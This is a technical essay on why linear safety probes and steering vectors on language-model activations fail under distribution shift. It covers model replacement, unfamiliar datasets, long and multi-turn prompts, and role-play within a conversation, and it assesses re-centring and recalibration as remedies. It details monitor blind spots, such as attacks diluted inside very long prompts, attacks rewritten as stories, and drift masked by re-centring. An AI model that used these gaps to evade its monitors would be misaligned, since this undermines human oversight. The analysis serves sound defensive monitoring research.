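Suppose activations on harmless text have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and activations on harmful text have mean $\mu + d$ and the same covariance. A probe with direction $w$ and bias $b$ gives harmless text an average score of $w\cdot\mu + b$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$. Harmful text scores $w\cdot d$ higher on average.

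If every activation moves by $m$, every score moves by $w\cdot m$. If the covariance becomes $\Sigma'$, the average scores stay the same and the standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma' w}$. If the concept's direction turns from $d$ to $d'$, the gap between the groups' average scores becomes $w\cdot d'$. Scores depend only on the component of the activations along $w$, so even a large shift at right angles to $w$ leaves them unchanged.

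If scores are normally distributed, a threshold set for 1% false alarms lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score. In a domain where harmless scores are one standard deviation higher, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above that domain's average, and 9.2% of harmless messages exceed it. A service that handles a million harmless messages a day would go from 10,000 false alarms to 92,000. If harmful scores rise by the same amount, the AUROC within the new domain stays the same, so it can't be used to detect this increase.

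The table extends the example. Harmful scores start 3 standard deviations above harmless ones, and the threshold never moves.

| Change in the new domain | False alarms | Harmful text caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| The spread of scores doubles | 12% | 63% | 0.86 |
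| The concept turns by 35 degrees | 1% | 55% | 0.96 |
| The concept turns by 60 degrees | 1% | 20% | 0.86 |

A new threshold fully corrects for a shift in the mean score. When the spread of scores doubles, a new threshold can restore the false-alarm rate but not the probe's lost ability to rank examples. AUROC alone can't distinguish a doubled spread from a 60-degree rotation of the direction, because both give 0.86.

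### Replacing the model

Developers usually make a chat or reasoning model by training a base model further, which changes the activations that a probe reads. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Marios Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on reasoning text from its larger R1 model.

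The training prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. In the successors, the difference in means between the two groups rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on held-out kinds of XSTest prompt changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

Geometry explains part of this. If both groups are spread equally in all directions, a rotation of $\theta$ leaves the old probe with $\cos\theta$ of the separation available in the new model, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was at right angles to $w$. Losing separation also has a limited effect on AUROC here, as a 14% loss lowers a score of 0.90 only to about 0.86. The two groups were also slightly easier to separate in the successors. For Qwen2.5-14B, a probe trained on the distilled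 model scored 0.923 there, compared with 0.899 for the base model's probe on the base model. The transferred probe could therefore lose some of the available separation and still score 0.903.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so a large angle isn't evidence of a change specific to safety.

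Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them, even though their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. A shift in the mean would produce this pattern.

Changing the dataset reduced performance more than changing the model did. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately, with AUROCs on the base models falling from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. Even with an AUROC of 0.84, a probe with normally distributed scores would catch only about 18% of toxic prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so these probes would not be good filters on their own at any threshold.

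A probe can't move directly between models that different companies trained from scratch, because their coordinates have no common meaning. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although the two models' activations have the same length. Their solution is to describe each text by its distances to a shared set of reference texts, called anchors. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$, do the same for each anchor $a_i$, and record the angle

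$$\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert} .$$

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles whatever the model, and a probe trained on one model's angles can read another's. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and they need no labels. (The angles are measured from the origin, so a large shared offset would squeeze them all together. Centring first might help.)

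Depending on the task, the transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model. Those averages cover only the models in the original test groups, and transfer to other model families was less reliable. On GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.52, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that model. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they fixed the false-alarm rate at 10% than when they measured AUROC.

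The anchors also have to cover the new text. When both the model and the dataset changed, a safety probe with anchors from BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, reached 0.65 on real conversations from Toxic-chat. It reached 0.80 when the two datasets were swapped. The real conversations were further from their nearest anchor, which suggests that poor coverage caused at least some of the difference.

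### Malicious-input probes on unfamiliar datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse failures. The researchers trained classifiers on seven models to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones, using Alpaca for the ordinary requests and one of two public collections for the malicious ones. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same sources, but the classifiers caught only 0% to 31% of the malicious requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, two collections not used in training.

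A probe with a detection rate of 0% may still have the right direction. If all scores fell far enough, it could rank every malicious request above every harmless one and still flag none of them. But a second experiment suggests that the probes had learned something other than harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased those versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

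Grammar might explain some of the near-zero detection rates. One of the malicious training collections, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to detect questions would do very well in training and then miss malicious commands.

When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. Word-count classifiers performed nearly as well as the probes on the original data, so the probes' high accuracy there was not good evidence that they detected anything beyond wording. Tsatsos similarly compared probes with a text-only classifier. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest, but for one model the advantage fell to 0.03 on OR-Bench.

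Smaller shifts can be harmless. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a probe that detects when a model has mixed up which person or thing in its prompt has which obligation. After a change to the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering information, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, without retraining. After two of these changes at once, it was still better in five. The probe may have held up because the task stayed the same throughout.

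### Probes in deployed systems

Two laboratories have published details of probes built for live products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that uses activations from all layers of Claude to detect dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores every token as Claude writes. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether it is blocked.

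In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In production, three earlier systems that used fine-tuned language models instead of probes refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of traffic, well below that target (an extra screening stage contributed to the last figure). The system with the probe flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in a month-long trial that began in December 2025. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which cleared about 99% of it. With this second check, a badly placed first threshold wastes computing time but is much less visible to users.

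Low refusal rates benefit users, but they don't show that the detector works as intended. If scores are lower in production than in WildChat, the system also misses more attacks. An overall rate can also hide higher error rates on some kinds of requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. If such requests made up 1% of traffic and 2% of them triggered a refusal, they would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

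Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they choose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on everyday prompts counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The data used to choose the thresholds contained only short prompts, and the harmless ones involved no coding. The tests used harmless coding prompts, conversations with several turns, and prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so they measure how well both the direction and the threshold transfer. The table gives percentages.

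| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, long prompts added to training | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest single tokens, 20 patterns | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 82.1 |

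The way a probe combines its token scores explains much of this. An average gives a 90-token attack inside a 900,000-token prompt one ten-thousandth of the weight, so the attack barely changes the score. Taking the highest token score avoids that, but it can make long prompts score higher than short ones even when they are harmless. If token scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8. This effect could explain the 82.1% in the last row, in which case a separate threshold for long prompts would help, but results at a single threshold can't confirm it.

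An attention probe learns which tokens to weight, but its weights add up to 1 over the whole prompt. When its training data included long prompts, it missed almost no long attacks, but training took 22 times the resources. The probe that uses ten-token windows did nearly as well without any long training examples.

Other shifts remained difficult. The training data for all these probes included multi-turn conversations, yet the ten-token-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, missed 26% of multi-turn attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that a Gemini model had rewritten as stories. None of the tests isolates a change of language. Nyoma's lie probe transferred from English to four other languages, but the lies in its data all came from the same fiction-game template.

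### True and false change places during a conversation

A concept's direction can also change within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B. They asked the model yes/no questions about basic science, supplied each answer in turn, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations at the answer. The probe separated true from false answers cleanly in an empty conversation. When they added an opening in which the user declares that today is opposite day and the model gives two reversed answers, false answers scored higher than true ones.

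A probe that detected whichever answer the situation called for would behave the same way. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled according to the actual facts. They then replayed two scripted conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still classified general science questions correctly, but it reversed true and false answers to questions about the conversation's topic.

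Centring can't fix this. For a question $q$ with a true answer $a^+$ and a false answer $a^-$, Lampinen and colleagues measure the margin

$$\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-) ,$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score. Subtracting any mean lowers both scores equally and leaves the margin negative, and a new threshold doesn't change it either. Checking the probe partway through the conversation with ordinary science questions would also have revealed nothing wrong.

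The cause seems to be role-play. When the script had two chatbots argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on related themes had much less effect. The changes were also weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one. The evidence comes from only a few conversations, and the consciousness questions are awkward because denying subjective experience is labeled as the factual answer. The chakra conversation doesn't have that problem and shows the same reversal.

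### Steering outside the reference data

Steering vectors have similar problems in new domains. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors built from contrasting examples were reliable only on inputs like those examples, and that using more than about 80 examples helped little. Tan and colleagues had found that changing the prompt usually weakened such vectors without making them useless.

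As with a confounder in matched pairs, averaging more examples shrinks random noise but not the systematic error from using the wrong domain. If the target feature has length 1, each pair's noise has length 4, the systematic error has length $\delta$, and both errors are at right angles to the feature, the average of $n$ pairs has a cosine with it of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 16/n + \delta^2}} .$$

Without a systematic error, going from 80 to 320 pairs raises the cosine from 0.91 to 0.98. With a systematic error of $\delta = 1$, the same increase raises it only from 0.67 to 0.70, and adding more pairs cannot raise it above 0.71. An eraser fitted in the wrong domain can also leave the concept readable, however much data it was fitted on.

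Instead of adding a fixed vector, one can intervene only when an activation leaves its normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to keep chat models in their usual assistant role. Its direction $v$ is the mean activation of ordinary assistant responses minus the mean for responses in which the model plays characters such as a ghost or a hermit. In simulated conversations, activations stayed near the assistant end of this direction during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in discussions of emotional problems or the nature of AI.

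The remedy is activation capping, which sets a lower limit $\tau$ on the projection:

$$h \to h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0) .$$

If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau = 5$, capping moves an activation with projection 3 up by 2 and leaves one with projection 7 unchanged. On prompts that use a persona to bypass a model's safeguards, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests.

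Lu and colleagues set the limit using projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and some in character. They tried four percentiles and found that the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. They note that the 25th percentile is close to the average projection of assistant responses. If so, and if the distribution is roughly symmetrical, the cap would alter about half of ordinary assistant responses as well as those that drift unusually far.

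The assistant's average is surprisingly low in the distribution, given that the direction points from the role-playing average towards the assistant's. Either a minority of role-playing responses have very low projections, or the percentiles are counted down from the assistant end. Any percentile of a mixed collection also depends on the mixture. Adding another hundred eccentric characters would lower the limit without changing the assistant's responses. A percentile of assistant responses alone would be easier to interpret and more stable.

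The 60% is harder to rely on elsewhere for two other reasons. First, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the percentile using the same kinds of test that produced this result, although they also tried the cap on several long conversations, where it prevented harmful replies. Second, the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position along the axis, so a low projection may partly reflect an emotional or philosophical topic. A limit set on other topics would treat that as a loss of persona.

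### Re-centring, recalibration and broader training data

The cheapest remedy is to re-centre the probe. The developer collects unlabelled activations from the new domain, computes their mean $m_D$, and uses

$$s(x) = w\cdot(x - m_D) + b' ,$$

with $b'$ set on similarly centred reference data. This removes a moved mean, and it needs no labels. There is little direct evidence for it in safety monitoring. The closest is Cyberey and colleagues' test, in which subtracting the mean of some new examples improved the correction of gender bias without changing the direction.

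The method assumes that the behaviour is about as common in the new data as in the reference data. If its share has risen from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$, the new mean contains more of the concept, and re-centring lowers every score by

$$(\pi - \pi_0)\; w\cdot d .$$

In the earlier example, where harmful messages score 3 standard deviations above harmless ones, if the harmful share of messages rises from 1% to 5%, re-centring lowers all scores by 0.12 standard deviations, and the probe catches 71% of harmful messages instead of 75%. If the share rises from 1% to 50%, re-centring lowers scores by 1.47 standard deviations, and the probe catches only 21%. It would then flag 11% of all messages, compared with 38% without re-centring.

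Re-centring is most dangerous when the behaviour increases slightly everywhere. If an update makes every reply a little more flattering, the mean moves along $w$. Once the developer subtracts the new mean, the average score is the same as before the update. Re-centring a persona monitor on conversations about emotional problems would likewise treat the average drift in those conversations as normal.

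When only the model has changed, a safer option is to run the same fixed texts through the old and new models and correct for the difference between their means. This requires that the two models' coordinates still correspond. The correction then doesn't depend on what users and the model do in deployment. It would still cancel a real change if the new model behaved worse on the fixed texts, so these should be written by people, and the model should only read them. This method doesn't correct for new kinds of text.

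Recalibration keeps the scores and moves the threshold. Setting the threshold on examples that people have confirmed are harmless restores the false-alarm rate whatever caused the shift, but it takes a fair amount of data. Among 1,000 harmless examples, about 10 will exceed a true 1% threshold, give or take 3, so the actual rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. A rate of 0.1% needs ten times as many examples for the same relative precision. Unlabelled traffic is easier to use and works well while the behaviour is rare, but a developer who keeps resetting the threshold to flag the top 1% of traffic will get the same number of alarms however common the behaviour becomes.

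Neither method can repair a turned direction, which requires new training data. What matters most is whether those data cover the shift. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on up to a million labels and measured their error, defined as 1 minus the AUROC. For judging whether statements are true in Qwen2.5 models, they fitted

$$E = E_N + (0.5 - E_N)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E_N = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

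where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ is the number of labels. With 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.32 for 1,000 labels, 0.103 for 100,000 and 0.098 for a million. Nine hundred thousand extra labels would buy almost nothing, even on test examples built in the same way as the training examples.

Broader data can help much more, as long prompts did for Google's attention probe and counterexamples did for von Klinski and colleagues' truth probe. But adding opposite-day examples did not stop the factuality probe from reversing in the chakra conversation, presumably because context changed the answers there in a way the examples did not cover.

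A developer who re-centres scores can keep the information this removes by recording $w\cdot m_D$, the amount subtracted from every score, each time they update the mean. If that amount starts to rise, someone should read a sample of the conversations before accepting the new mean as normal.
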